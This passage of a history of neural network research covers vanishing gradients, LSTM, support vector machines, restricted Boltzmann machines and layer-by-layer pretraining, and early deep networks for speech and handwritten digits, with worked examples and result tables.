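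The concern about larger problems was older. In the introduction to the 1969 edition, Minsky and Papert had written that learning machines usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as tasks became harder. They wanted to know how training time and the size of the weights would grow.

The experiments of 1986 gave some reason to worry about both. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert pointed out that a network had needed 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or, and he wanted a theory that would explain the number. By the same count, Rumelhart and colleagues' run on the parity of four inputs took 45,200 presentations. Training took about 20 times as long with twice as many inputs, though these were single runs with different networks.

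In their symmetry network, the largest weight was about four times the smallest. Each pair of inputs needed a weight twice as large as the last, so in the same solution for 100 inputs, the largest weight would be about 560 trillion times the smallest. No realistic training run would find weights so finely balanced. A wider network could avoid the problem by using two hidden units for each pair of inputs, one to detect when only the left input is on and one to detect when only the right is on. Its weights could then all be similar in size.

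Parity and symmetry are unusually difficult tasks because no single input is evidence for either answer. Handwritten digits are easier, and LeNet-5 learned to read them very accurately. Its success supports a 1969 remark that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", since LeNet-5's designers had built assumptions about images into its connections.

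The warning about local minima has proved less accurate. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely found poor minima in networks with spare connections, and later researchers had similar experience with much larger networks. Schmidhuber cites proofs from the early 1990s that finding weights to fit a training set exactly is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. But these proofs concern the worst case, and a useful network does not have to fit its training examples exactly.

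In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) considered networks promising for pattern recognition, criticized symbolic programs as too rigid, and wanted researchers to combine the two. But he also called purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", and thought they lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory. "Inherently" was too strong, because networks trained by backpropagation now write programs and prove theorems. He was right that the networks of 1990 had inadequate short-term memory, and researchers soon found out why.

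### Why the error signal fades

Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, examined the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, which Schmidhuber supervised. He wanted to know why recurrent networks took so long to learn to remember earlier inputs. For example, a network that steers a vehicle through a maze may receive an error only at a dead end, long after the wrong turn.

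The explanation follows from the formula for a hidden unit's error signal. In a chain of layers with one unit each, every step back multiplies the signal by a weight w and a slope s:

δ (early layer) = δ (last layer) × (w₁ × s₁) × (w₂ × s₂) × (w₃ × s₃) × …

A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so with weights of 1, each layer passes back at most a quarter of the signal. After ten layers, less than a millionth is left. The table assumes every slope has its maximum value.

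| Weight | Factor per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000000000009 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00000095 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

When the gradient shrinks on its way back through the network, the last layers learn while the first ones stay close to their random starting weights, much like the fixed first layer of Rosenblatt's perceptron. Training may then seem to have reached a local minimum, although further training would still slowly reduce the error. A higher learning rate does not solve the problem, because it speeds up the late layers as much as the early ones.

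Hochreiter explained in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* that larger weights don't easily solve the problem either, because they tend to push a unit's total away from 0, to where the sigmoid is flatter. If a unit has no bias and receives an input of 1, a weight of about 1.5 gives the largest factor, 0.22. A weight of 4 gives 0.07, and a weight of 10 gives about 0.0005.

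In a network with many units, the signal comes back by many routes, whose contributions can add up or cancel. Hochreiter derived a limit that allows for all of them. If a recurrent network has n units and no weight is larger than w in either direction, going back t steps multiplies the signal by at most

n × (n × w ÷ 4)ᵗ

With 100 units and weights no larger than 0.02, this limit halves at every step, and after 20 steps at most about a ten-thousandth of the signal remains. The formula guarantees that the signal will vanish only if n × w is below 4. Above that, the signal may shrink, hold steady or grow.

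### Exploding gradients and secure memories

The error signal in a single recurrent unit can either shrink or grow. Suppose a sigmoid unit feeds its value back to itself with a weight of 8 and has a bias of −4. If its value is 0.5, its next total input is 8 × 0.5 − 4 = 0, so the value stays at 0.5 and the sigmoid's slope is 0.25. Each step back then multiplies the error signal by 8 × 0.25 = 2, and 30 steps multiply it by about a billion. This is an exploding gradient, and one update based on it can ruin weights that took a long time to learn.

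The value of 0.5 is also unstable, because any small disturbance doubles at each step. A slightly higher value climbs until it settles near 0.98, and a slightly lower one falls to about 0.02, so the unit can store a yes or a no. Near either resting value, a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, which keeps the memory stable. But the error signal shrinks by the same factor at each step on the way back, so less than a ten-millionth of it remains after ten steps.

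Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that storing information for a long time generally conflicts with learning by gradient descent. Secure storage requires later disturbances to die out, but the gradient then vanishes too, so gradient descent has trouble learning what to store. In a network with many units, each time step multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives instead of a single factor, and *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty to the product of these matrices.

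Hochreiter's thesis came almost three years before the 1994 paper, but it was in German and had fewer potential readers. In *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) referred readers to the 1994 paper, which Bengio had co-written, for the details of both vanishing and exploding gradients. Schmidhuber, who supervised Hochreiter's thesis, calls it a milestone. Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient first, but both judgments of importance come from people with a stake in the matter.

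The problem is harder to avoid in a recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every step, than in a layered network, where each layer has its own. Researchers later found that better starting weights and different units greatly reduced the fading in layered networks.

### Long short-term memory

Hochreiter's thesis also proposed a remedy: memory units that could hold information for any length of time and pass the error signal back at constant strength. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) developed it into the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its memory cells updates its content by addition:

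new content = old content + gate × new input

If the old content rises by 0.1, the new content also rises by 0.1. Because this rate of change is exactly 1, the error signal can travel back through a thousand steps inside the cell without shrinking or growing.

With addition alone, a cell that holds 1 and receives an irrelevant input of 0.5 at each of the next 100 steps would end up holding 51. The gate, a sigmoid unit, prevents this by multiplying each input by its own value before the cell adds it. If that value is 0.001, the cell ends up holding only 1.05. Another gate controls when the cell's content affects the rest of the network. Training adjusts the weights into both gates, so the network learns when to store something and when to use it.

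The 1997 program calculated only part of the gradient. It cut off the error signal at certain points outside the cell's main path, which left the long-range signal intact. In 2000 Felix Gers and colleagues added a gate that lets a cell discard old content. If that gate stays at 0.99, a little over a third of the error signal remains after 100 steps.

Hochreiter's later paper compared LSTM with older methods on a simple memory task. The network had to predict the last symbol of a sequence, which was always the same as the first. The first symbol was one of two, and the filler symbols in between were the same in either case. Real-time recurrent learning, one of the older methods, calculates the gradient forward in time, but it still works poorly when distant inputs have almost no effect on the error.

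| Method | Steps to remember | Successful runs | Training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78% at best | About 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | None | Over 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | None | Over 5,000,000 |
| LSTM | 100 | All | 5,040 |

In a harder version of the task with random filler symbols, LSTM needed about 31,000 training sequences to remember something for 100 steps and about 49,000, only about 60 per cent more, to remember it for 1,000 steps.

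These results are strong evidence that the cells overcame the fading, but the tasks were artificial, and LSTM's inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, chose them. The two had found that some long-memory tasks were so simple that guessing the weights at random worked better than more sophisticated methods. In 1969, Minsky and Papert had called for this kind of comparison with random search.

LSTM made networks deep in time by letting a signal pass through hundreds of steps, but it did not by itself make networks with many ordinary layers easier to train.

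### Support vector machines

Other researchers avoided hidden units. Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun also worked, developed the support vector machine in the early 1990s. In its simplest form, it has one layer of weights, like a perceptron. The weights must give a total of at least 1 for every example of one class and at most −1 for every example of the other. The machine uses the set of weights that meets these conditions with the smallest sum of squares, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A common variant tolerates some errors.

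The error surface for this problem is shaped like a single bowl, so any local minimum is also the best solution. This isn't guaranteed for a network with hidden units. If we swap two of its hidden units along with all their weights, the error stays the same, but weights halfway between the two versions usually give a much larger error. The error surface therefore has at least two separate low points.

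A support vector machine draws curved boundaries by comparing examples with a fixed formula called the kernel. One kernel multiplies the matching inputs of two examples, adds up the products, adds 1 and squares the result. Exclusive-or has four examples, and if we code the inputs as 1 for on and −1 for off, each example scores 9 against itself and 1 against each of the other three. To classify an example, the machine divides its four scores by 8 and adds them up for each class. The example's own class gets 9/8 from the example itself and 1/8 from the other member, while the opposite class gets 1/8 from each of its two members. The right class therefore leads by 1 for all four examples.

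The kernel serves as a hidden layer, but people choose it in advance. The kernel in the example in effect gives the machine the product of every pair of inputs, so the machine cannot compute the parity of three inputs, which requires the product of all three. Minsky and Papert's theorems about fixed first layers therefore apply to it, and Liu describes one type of machine in Minsky and Papert's book as a support vector machine. Researchers who gave up multilayer networks for kernels returned to a fixed first layer, though a much richer one than Rosenblatt's.

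Researchers who switched from neural networks to support vector machines had good reasons. They no longer had to choose starting weights or wonder whether another run would find a better solution, and Vapnik's theory related the width of the margin to the expected error on new examples. The method also worked well on small data sets. Large ones were harder to handle, since 60,000 examples form about 1.8 billion pairs to compare.

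In a 1998 comparison by LeCun and colleagues, standard support vector machines made less than half as many errors on handwritten digits as ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers. The support vector machines had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done equally well with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way. Only convolutional networks matched the best support vector machines. These results cover one kind of data and do not show which method was better in general.

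### How far the field retreated

In his foreword to the 2017 reissue of *Perceptrons*, Léon Bottou writes that neural network research "died again" after the late 1980s and reappeared two decades later as deep learning. Yet during those two decades he co-wrote LeCun's 1998 paper, which describes a network that banks were using to read millions of cheques.

Networks also remained in use in particle physics, where they sorted the results of collisions. Schmidhuber mentions a 1993 network for recognizing fingerprints and another that won a contest to predict the pulses of a chaotic laser. He also cites dozens of papers from the 1990s on faster training, simpler networks and learning without labels. This list is good evidence that research continued, but not that it kept its share of attention. Schmidhuber acknowledges a bias towards work he knew well, especially that of his own group.

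Stories of rejected papers and hostile reviewers come mostly from people whose methods later succeeded. They may well be true, but researchers in every field have papers rejected, and those whose ideas failed have less reason to talk about it. Yearly counts of papers, grants and jobs would be better evidence of a decline in neural network research than these stories.

Still, Schmidhuber's account supports the view that deep networks had lost ground, even though he has long argued that important work on them was going on throughout the 1990s. He writes that they "finally attracted wide-spread attention" only in the new millennium, mainly by outperforming alternatives such as kernel machines.

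## Layer-by-layer pretraining and the return of deep networks, 2006

In the early 1980s Hinton had preferred the Boltzmann machine to backpropagation, but Boltzmann machines learned too slowly to be useful. Twenty years later, a simplified version helped bring deep networks back. Hinton's group used it to train a network one layer at a time without labels, a stage called pretraining. A second stage, fine-tuning, then adjusted all the layers together, usually by backpropagation. By the end of 2006, groups in Montreal and New York had related methods.

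### From the Boltzmann machine to the restricted version

A Boltzmann machine has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. Every unit is either on or off, and each combination of states has an energy. The probability of a combination is proportional to e raised to the power of minus its energy, so combinations with low energy are the most probable.

In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) compared the two phases of learning to waking and sleeping. In the wake phase, the program sets the visible units to a training image and lets the hidden units switch on and off at random until their probabilities settle. It then slightly raises the weight between any two connected units that are both on. In the sleep phase, all the units run freely, and the program lowers the weights between pairs that are both on. The changes balance once the machine produces images like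 the training images by itself. But the probabilities can take a very long time to settle, especially after the weights have grown.

The restricted Boltzmann machine, which Paul Smolensky described in the PDP book in 1986, has connections between the visible and hidden layers but none within a layer. Its energy is

E = −(sum of all bᵢvᵢ) − (sum of all cⱼhⱼ) − (sum of all vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢ and hⱼ are the states of the visible and hidden units (1 if on, 0 if off), b and c are their biases, and w is the weight between two units.

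Suppose two pixels each have a bias of −1, and a single hidden unit has a bias of −2 and a weight of 2 to each pixel. The energy is 0 when all three are off or all three are on, and 1 when just one pixel is on, whether the hidden unit is on or off. Across all eight combinations, the pixels are both on about 30 per cent of the time and both off about 30 per cent of the time, while each of the two mixed images appears about 20 per cent of the time. The hidden unit makes the pixels tend to agree, even though they are not directly connected.

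Hidden units are easy to sample in this machine because, for a given image, they do not affect one another. Switching on hidden unit j lowers the energy by cⱼ plus the sum of its vᵢwᵢⱼ, whatever the states of the other hidden units, so the unit should be on with probability equal to the sigmoid of that total. In the example, the total is −2 + 2 + 2 = 2 when both pixels are on, which gives a probability of 0.88. The program can draw all the hidden units at once, so the wake phase takes a single step. If the hidden units were connected to each other, each one's probability would depend on the others, and the program would have to keep updating them in turn.

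The sleep phase is still slow, because the two layers have to update each other many times. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton published in 2002, cuts it short:

1. Set the visible units to a training image.
2. Switch each hidden unit on or off at random, according to its probability.
3. Draw new states for the visible units from the hidden ones. This gives a reconstruction of the image.
4. Draw the hidden units again, this time from the reconstruction.
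5. For each weight, compare how often its two units were on together with the training images and with the reconstructions. Change the weight by the difference, multiplied by the learning rate.

If the two pixels in the example always match in the training images and are on half the time, the first pixel and the hidden unit are on together about 44 per cent of the time with the training images and 37 per cent with the reconstructions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by about 0.007, which makes the pixels agree slightly more often. This shortcut generally only approximates the gradient from a full sleep phase, but it works well in practice.

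### Stacking the layers

A trained restricted Boltzmann machine turns each image into a pattern of hidden activity. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a second machine on these patterns and a third on the second machine's hidden activity. The result was a "deep belief net", which can also run from the top down to produce images.

"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" addresses a difficulty known as explaining away. In its example, a house jumps, which could happen because of an earthquake or because a truck hit it. The two causes are rare and unrelated. But if we know that the house jumped and then learn that there was an earthquake, a truck becomes much less likely. Hidden causes depend on one another once we have seen the data, so a program cannot sample them separately.

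Hinton and colleagues solved this by imagining an endless stack of further layers, all with the same weights. These layers make the causes depend on one another in exactly the opposite way, so the two effects cancel. Hinton and colleagues showed that this stack is equivalent to a single restricted Boltzmann machine. A program can therefore train this machine, freeze its weights as the bottom layer, and then improve the layers above.

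They also proved that adding a layer in this way never worsens a lower bound on the probability the model gives to the training data. But the proof assumes exact learning, so it does not cover contrastive divergence, which they used in practice.

Their network for handwritten digits had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. After layer-by-layer training, which took a few hours per layer, it misclassified 2.49 per cent of the MNIST test digits. Fine-tuning reduced the error rate to 1.25 per cent, and the whole process took about a week. The fine-tuning used a version of Hinton's older wake-sleep algorithm instead of backpropagation. Wake-sleep alternately adjusts the weights for producing images and the weights for recognizing them.

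The table compares methods with no built-in knowledge of images.

| Method | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers, older training method | 2.95% |
| Comparison with the most similar training images | 2.8% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.53% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units | 1.51% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Deep belief net | 1.25% |

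Hinton and colleagues' network misclassified 15 fewer digits out of 10,000 than the support vector machine. This was a lead of 0.15 percentage points, only slightly more than the uncertainty of about 0.1 points that LeCun and colleagues had estimated for such error rates. When Hinton and colleagues trained the network for another six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12 and 1.31 per cent. Convolutional networks, which have built-in knowledge of images, had already reached 0.95 per cent, or 0.4 per cent with distorted training images.

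Most of the improvement between the worst and best networks in the table came without pretraining, when the error rate fell from 2.95 to 1.51 per cent. The network with 1.51 per cent errors used a different measure of error and a carefully chosen penalty on large weights. Backpropagation in ordinary networks had therefore performed well below its potential in the 1990s. But these networks had only one or two hidden layers, whereas Hinton's group had trained a network with three densely connected hidden layers.

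### The deep autoencoder

*Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, July 2006) used backpropagation for fine-tuning. The task was to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The standard method, principal component analysis, describes each image by its position along a few straight directions. This uses more numbers than necessary if the data follow a curve. For example, any point on a given circle can be located by one number, its angle, but a method limited to straight directions needs two.

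A deep autoencoder can learn such curved descriptions. For digits, Hinton and Salakhutdinov pretrained a stack of four restricted Boltzmann machines that converted 784 pixels into 30 numbers through layers of 1,000, 500, 250 and 30 units. They then attached a mirror image of the stack, with the same starting weights, to turn the 30 numbers back into 784 pixels. Finally, they used backpropagation through the whole network to reduce the reconstruction error, allowing the weights in the two halves to differ.

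| Images | Deep autoencoder | Squared error per image | Principal component analysis | Squared error per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curves | 6 numbers | 1.44 | 18 numbers | 5.90 |
| Handwritten digits | 30 numbers | 3.00 | 30 numbers | 13.87 |
| Patches of faces | 30 numbers | 126 | 30 numbers | 135 |

The autoencoder's error was 78 per cent lower on the digits but only 7 per cent lower on the faces. Hinton and Salakhutdinov also compressed 804,414 news stories to ten numbers each. These codes worked better for finding similar stories than codes from an established method based on principal component analysis.

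The network for the curves had 11 hidden layers. Without pretraining, it produced the average of the training images for every input, even after prolonged fine-tuning. This is the best a network can do if no information about the particular image gets through its middle layer. Hinton and Salakhutdinov attributed the failure to vanishing gradients when the starting weights were small, and to poor local minima when they were large. The result was strong evidence that pretraining made it possible to train a network that backpropagation alone, as people then used it, could not. The evidence that depth itself helped was weaker, because the advantage of deep autoencoders over shallow ones with the same number of weights disappeared as that number grew.

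They also fine-tuned a digit classifier by backpropagation and got an error rate of 1.2 per cent, which they compared with a best reported rate of 1.6 per cent for networks with random starting weights. Hinton's earlier paper had listed rates of 1.51 and 1.53 per cent for such networks, so the comparison slightly overstated the gain.

### Ordinary autoencoders and a convolutional network

On 21 August 2006, less than four weeks after that paper appeared, Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal issued a technical report on the same approach. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2006) also argued for depth. The universal approximation theorems had shown that one hidden layer is sufficient if it is large enough, but Bengio's group argued that, according to the theory of circuits, a shallow network may need exponentially more units than a deep one to represent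 certain functions.

"Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks" showed that ordinary autoencoders with one hidden layer could replace Boltzmann machines in pretraining. Gradient descent trains each autoencoder to reproduce its input. The program then discards the output layer and uses the hidden activity as the input to the next autoencoder. The error travels back through only one hidden layer at a time, so it is unlikely to vanish. As with Boltzmann machines, the pretrained networks made fewer errors on new images than networks with random starting weights.

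An autoencoder with more hidden units than inputs might copy its input without learning anything about it. In 2008 Pascal Vincent and colleagues therefore set some of the inputs to zero at random and trained the network to reconstruct the complete input.

Yann LeCun's group, by then at New York University, found a different way to keep a network from just copying its input. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues allowed only a few hidden units to be strongly active for any one image. The function that enforced this was almost flat most of the time, so backpropagation through it failed. Their program instead alternated between finding the best hidden activity for an image and adjusting the weights to produce it. When trained on digits, the hidden units learned to detect short pieces of pen stroke.

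They used 50 of these detectors as the first layer of a convolutional network and trained the rest with backpropagation. The design followed LeNet-5 but had many more feature maps.

| Network | Errors on test digits | With distorted images in training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, random starting weights | 0.70% | 0.49% |
| Larger network, pretrained first layer | 0.60% | 0.39% |

The original LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.95 per cent, so enlarging it helped more than pretraining its first layer did. The rate of 0.39 per cent was the lowest yet reported on these digits, but Ranzato and colleagues acknowledged that it was not statistically different from the previous record of 0.40 per cent. Their main contribution was to show that learning without labels could still help a network that already had much knowledge about images built in.

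### Optimization or generalization

Pretraining could have helped with optimization, by making it easier for gradient descent to reduce the error on the training examples, or with generalization, by leading to weights that worked better on new examples. Bengio's group had found evidence for better optimization. When they limited the top hidden layer to 20 units, so that it could not fit the training set without help from the layers below, the pretrained networks reached a lower training error than those without pretraining.

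Erhan, Bengio and colleagues studied the question much more thoroughly in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). On MNIST, they trained networks of different depths from up to 400 random starting points each. Without pretraining, the test error rose beyond two hidden layers, and they could not train networks with five. With pretraining, the test error fell steadily up to four layers and varied much less from run to run.

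They also tested a simple explanation, that pretraining just gives the weights a better range of sizes. They drew new starting weights at random from the same range of values as the pretrained ones, which kept the sizes but destroyed the learned patterns.

| Starting weights | Test errors, one hidden layer | Test errors, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, usual sizes | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random, sizes as after pretraining | 1.94% | 1.69% |
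| Pretrained | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The sizes accounted for very little of the benefit, so the patterns in the weights must have mattered.

Several results favoured the explanation that pretraining improves generalization. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks with the same training error, the pretrained ones did better on test digits. Pretraining helped networks with large layers but harmed those with small ones, as one would expect if it restricts what a network can learn, since small networks have less capacity to spare. The original experiment with 20 top units had stopped training early, which can hide how far the training error would eventually fall. When Erhan and colleagues repeated it and let training continue, the pretrained networks ended with a higher training error but a lower test error.

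Erhan and colleagues tested whether pretraining was only a restriction of this kind by training networks on ten million digits, most of them distorted versions of real ones. A restriction should help less as the training set grows, but the benefit of pretraining did not fade, and a pretrained network even made fewer errors on its own training examples. The researchers concluded that the starting point matters because gradient descent soon settles into one region of possible weights and rarely leaves it. Pretraining places the network in a region where the hidden units already represent the main ways images vary.

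Pretraining appears to have helped both generalization and optimization, depending on the task. For classifiers trained on a limited number of digits, most of the gain was in generalization. For the deep autoencoders, pretraining also greatly reduced the training error, which suggests that it helped optimization. The failure of five-layer classifiers without pretraining suggests the same. These experiments used sigmoid units and small images, and Erhan and colleagues warned that other data might lead to different conclusions.

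### The Canadian programme and the name "deep learning"

The groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York were in close contact. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, which brought them together at workshops and summer schools. In a paper that lists the institute as an affiliation, Hinton (2005) described a digit network with three hidden layers and 1.7 million connections, so some researchers knew the main result before 2006. At the institute's 2006 summer school in Toronto, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato presented the New York group's method in the slides *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, 2006). LeCun is listed in the journal as the person who communicated the deep belief net paper. At a conference that December, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues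 (2006) presented Hinton's results in their slides and directed the audience to Ranzato's poster the next day.

These contacts help explain how three groups published related methods within a year. They also mean that early support for pretraining came largely from people who already believed in neural networks. Still, the groups found similar benefits using different learning methods, which is better evidence than if they had all used the same one.

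Hinton argues that the restricted Boltzmann machine mattered most because it persuaded people that deep networks could work. He calls such machines "historical enzymes" because they made a transition possible, and researchers stopped using them after finding other ways to choose starting weights. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) likewise describes Hinton's deep, densely connected networks as a milestone and notes that other methods later achieved the same performance.

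The new work came to be called "deep learning". The 2006 papers refer to "deep belief nets", "deep autoencoders" and "deep networks". In his May 2008 slides, *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) still put "Deep" in quotation marks on one page. He defined the subject as learning "a hierarchy of internal representations", which was broad enough to include the convolutional networks he had been training since the 1980s. By 2010 Erhan and colleagues were using "deep learning" as an established term.

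Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, dated the term "deep learning" to around 2006. In later histories he identified two earlier uses. Rina Dechter used it in 1986 for a way of learning from dead ends in a search, unrelated to neural networks, and Igor Aizenberg and colleagues applied it to networks of threshold units in 2000. Neither use is known to have influenced the researchers of 2006, who made the term popular.

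### Schmidhuber's stack of 1991

Fifteen years earlier, Schmidhuber had pretrained a deep stack of recurrent networks without labels. Each network in the stack learned to predict its next input and passed to the network above only the inputs it failed to predict.

He called this "the principle of history compression" in the 1991 conference paper *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*. Suppose a long sequence repeats the letters "abc" but has an x in one place. A network that has learned the pattern can predict nearly everything except the x, so the next network receives little more than that letter. No information is lost, because anyone with the first network could fill in the letters it predicted. The first network may also have to pass on when the x occurred, since otherwise two sequences with the x in different places could look the same.

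This helps with the vanishing gradient because the top network processes a much shorter sequence. If only ten of 1,200 inputs are surprising, an error signal at the top has to travel back ten steps instead of 1,200. Schmidhuber reports that in an experiment published in 1993, the stack made it possible to learn a classification task that required linking events 1,200 steps apart. *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression* (Schmidhuber, 1992) also describes a version with only two networks. The lower network learns to predict the upper network's hidden units as well as its own inputs, and so acquires longer-lasting memories.

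| | Schmidhuber's stack | Hinton's deep belief net |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sequences | Single images |
| What each level learns | To predict its next input | How probable different inputs are |
| What it passes up | The inputs it failed to predict | A new description of every input |
| Where the depth comes from | Mainly the number of time steps | The number of layers |
| Main benefit for later training | A shorter sequence to learn from | Better starting weights |

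Both methods train one level at a time without labels, using each level's output to train the next, and then use labels to learn the actual task. The idea was therefore not new in 2006, and Schmidhuber has a strong claim to priority for pretraining a deep stack in this way. Ivakhnenko had already trained networks layer by layer in the 1960s, though he fitted each layer to the final targets. Dana Ballard published ideas for stacks of autoencoders in 1987, which Schmidhuber relates, in his own timeline, to the feedforward networks of 2006.

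However, Hinton's group provided a way to train a deep feedforward network on images, which the 1991 system had not. They also provided a proof about adding layers and results on a widely used test. Their 2006 approach relied more than the 1991 system on fine-tuning by backpropagation, which let the later layers correct the earlier ones.

Neither Hinton and Salakhutdinov nor Ranzato and colleagues cited Schmidhuber's work, and they do not appear to have built on it. They may have known of it, but their methods had clear sources elsewhere. Hinton's came from the Boltzmann machine and contrastive divergence, and Ranzato's from earlier work on sparse descriptions of images. By then, Schmidhuber's own group had turned to LSTM networks, which could bridge similarly long gaps without pretraining and learned some tasks that the 1991 system could not.

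## Deep networks without pretraining, 2009 to 2012

The pretrained networks of 2006 recognized digits and compressed small images, tasks that mattered mainly to researchers. By the end of 2012, deep networks were transcribing speech on Android phones and had won a major contest for recognizing objects in photographs. The speech networks used pretraining but the photograph network did not, so the two successes give different evidence about how much the 2006 work mattered.

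### Speech sounds in Toronto

Speech recognition was a demanding test because many groups had spent decades improving the same kind of system. These systems used a hidden Markov model to represent the order of sounds, and a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to score how well each moment of a recording fitted each sound.

In 2009, two of Hinton's students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, replaced the Gaussian mixture with a pretrained network, which they and Hinton described in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. The network took in 11 overlapping slices of sound, which together covered about an eighth of a second, and calculated a probability for each of 183 labels, three for each of 61 speech sounds. The best version had four hidden layers of 2,048 units, a fifth layer of 128, and nearly 14 million weights. The group trained it on a graphics processor, a chip for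 drawing computer images that does many simple calculations at once.

On TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences, the network's error rate for single sounds was 23.0 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best earlier result. But Mohamed and his co-authors did not train the same network from random starting weights, so their result does not show how much pretraining contributed.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) later reported that comparison for networks with six hidden layers in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. The error rate was 23.4 per cent with random starting weights and 22.4 per cent with pretraining, so a deep network could beat the old record without pretraining. Using a plainer description of the sound's frequencies as input lowered the error rate by 1.7 points, more than pretraining did.

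### From one laboratory to four

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (2013) that the first network was only slightly better than the best existing single system. Researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to continue. In 2010 Mohamed published *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition* with two of them, Yu and Deng. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton said that his students joined several leading speech groups, and that a system based on stacked restricted Boltzmann machines went into production at Google in 2012.

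Groups in Toronto and at Microsoft, Google and IBM wrote the 2012 review, which compared deep networks with well-tuned Gaussian mixture systems on larger tasks. The error rates are for words, except Bing's, which are for whole sentences.

| Task | Hours of speech for the deep network | Older system | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
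| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |

A deep network beat Google's older system, which had learned from far more speech. On Switchboard, a deep network did about as well as an older system trained on 2,000 hours of speech.

The Switchboard experiments also show where the improvement came from. Each neural network in the next table had about 45 million weights before the last step, which removed two-thirds of the weights.

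| System | Word errors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring slices of sound as input | 25.7% |
| Pretrained network with seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| The same, with more accurate timing of the training labels | 18.6% |
| The same, without its smallest weights | 18.5% |

Going from one hidden layer to seven cut the error rate by about 6 points. Pretraining accounted for less than 1 point on this task, and for even less in networks with five or more hidden layers. Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the overall gain to the neighbouring slices and to separate output labels for the same sound in different surroundings. Such labels were already standard in the older systems.

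An experiment with the Bing recordings compared labelled and unlabelled data. When the researchers added 24 hours of speech for pretraining only, sentence accuracy rose from 69.6 to 69.8 per cent. When they also used the labels of the extra speech in fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 71.7 per cent.

Deng and colleagues concluded that pretraining had triggered the breakthrough in speech but was unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled data. With that much data, its main effect was to give the starting weights roughly the right size, which simpler methods could also do. Erhan and colleagues, however, had found that the size of the starting weights explained very little of pretraining's benefit on handwritten digits. The difference is probably due to the amount of data, since their study used tens of thousands of labelled images, whereas 309 hours of speech contain over 100 million labelled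 slices.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

In 2010 Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland tried a much simpler approach to handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they trained ordinary densely connected networks with backpropagation from random starting weights, without pretraining or convolution. Before every pass through the data, a program rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training images in new ways, so the network hardly ever received the same image twice and could not simply memorize them.

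| Hidden layers | Weights | Hours of training | Errors on test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 million | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 million | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 million | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 million | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 million | 107.7 | 0.44% |

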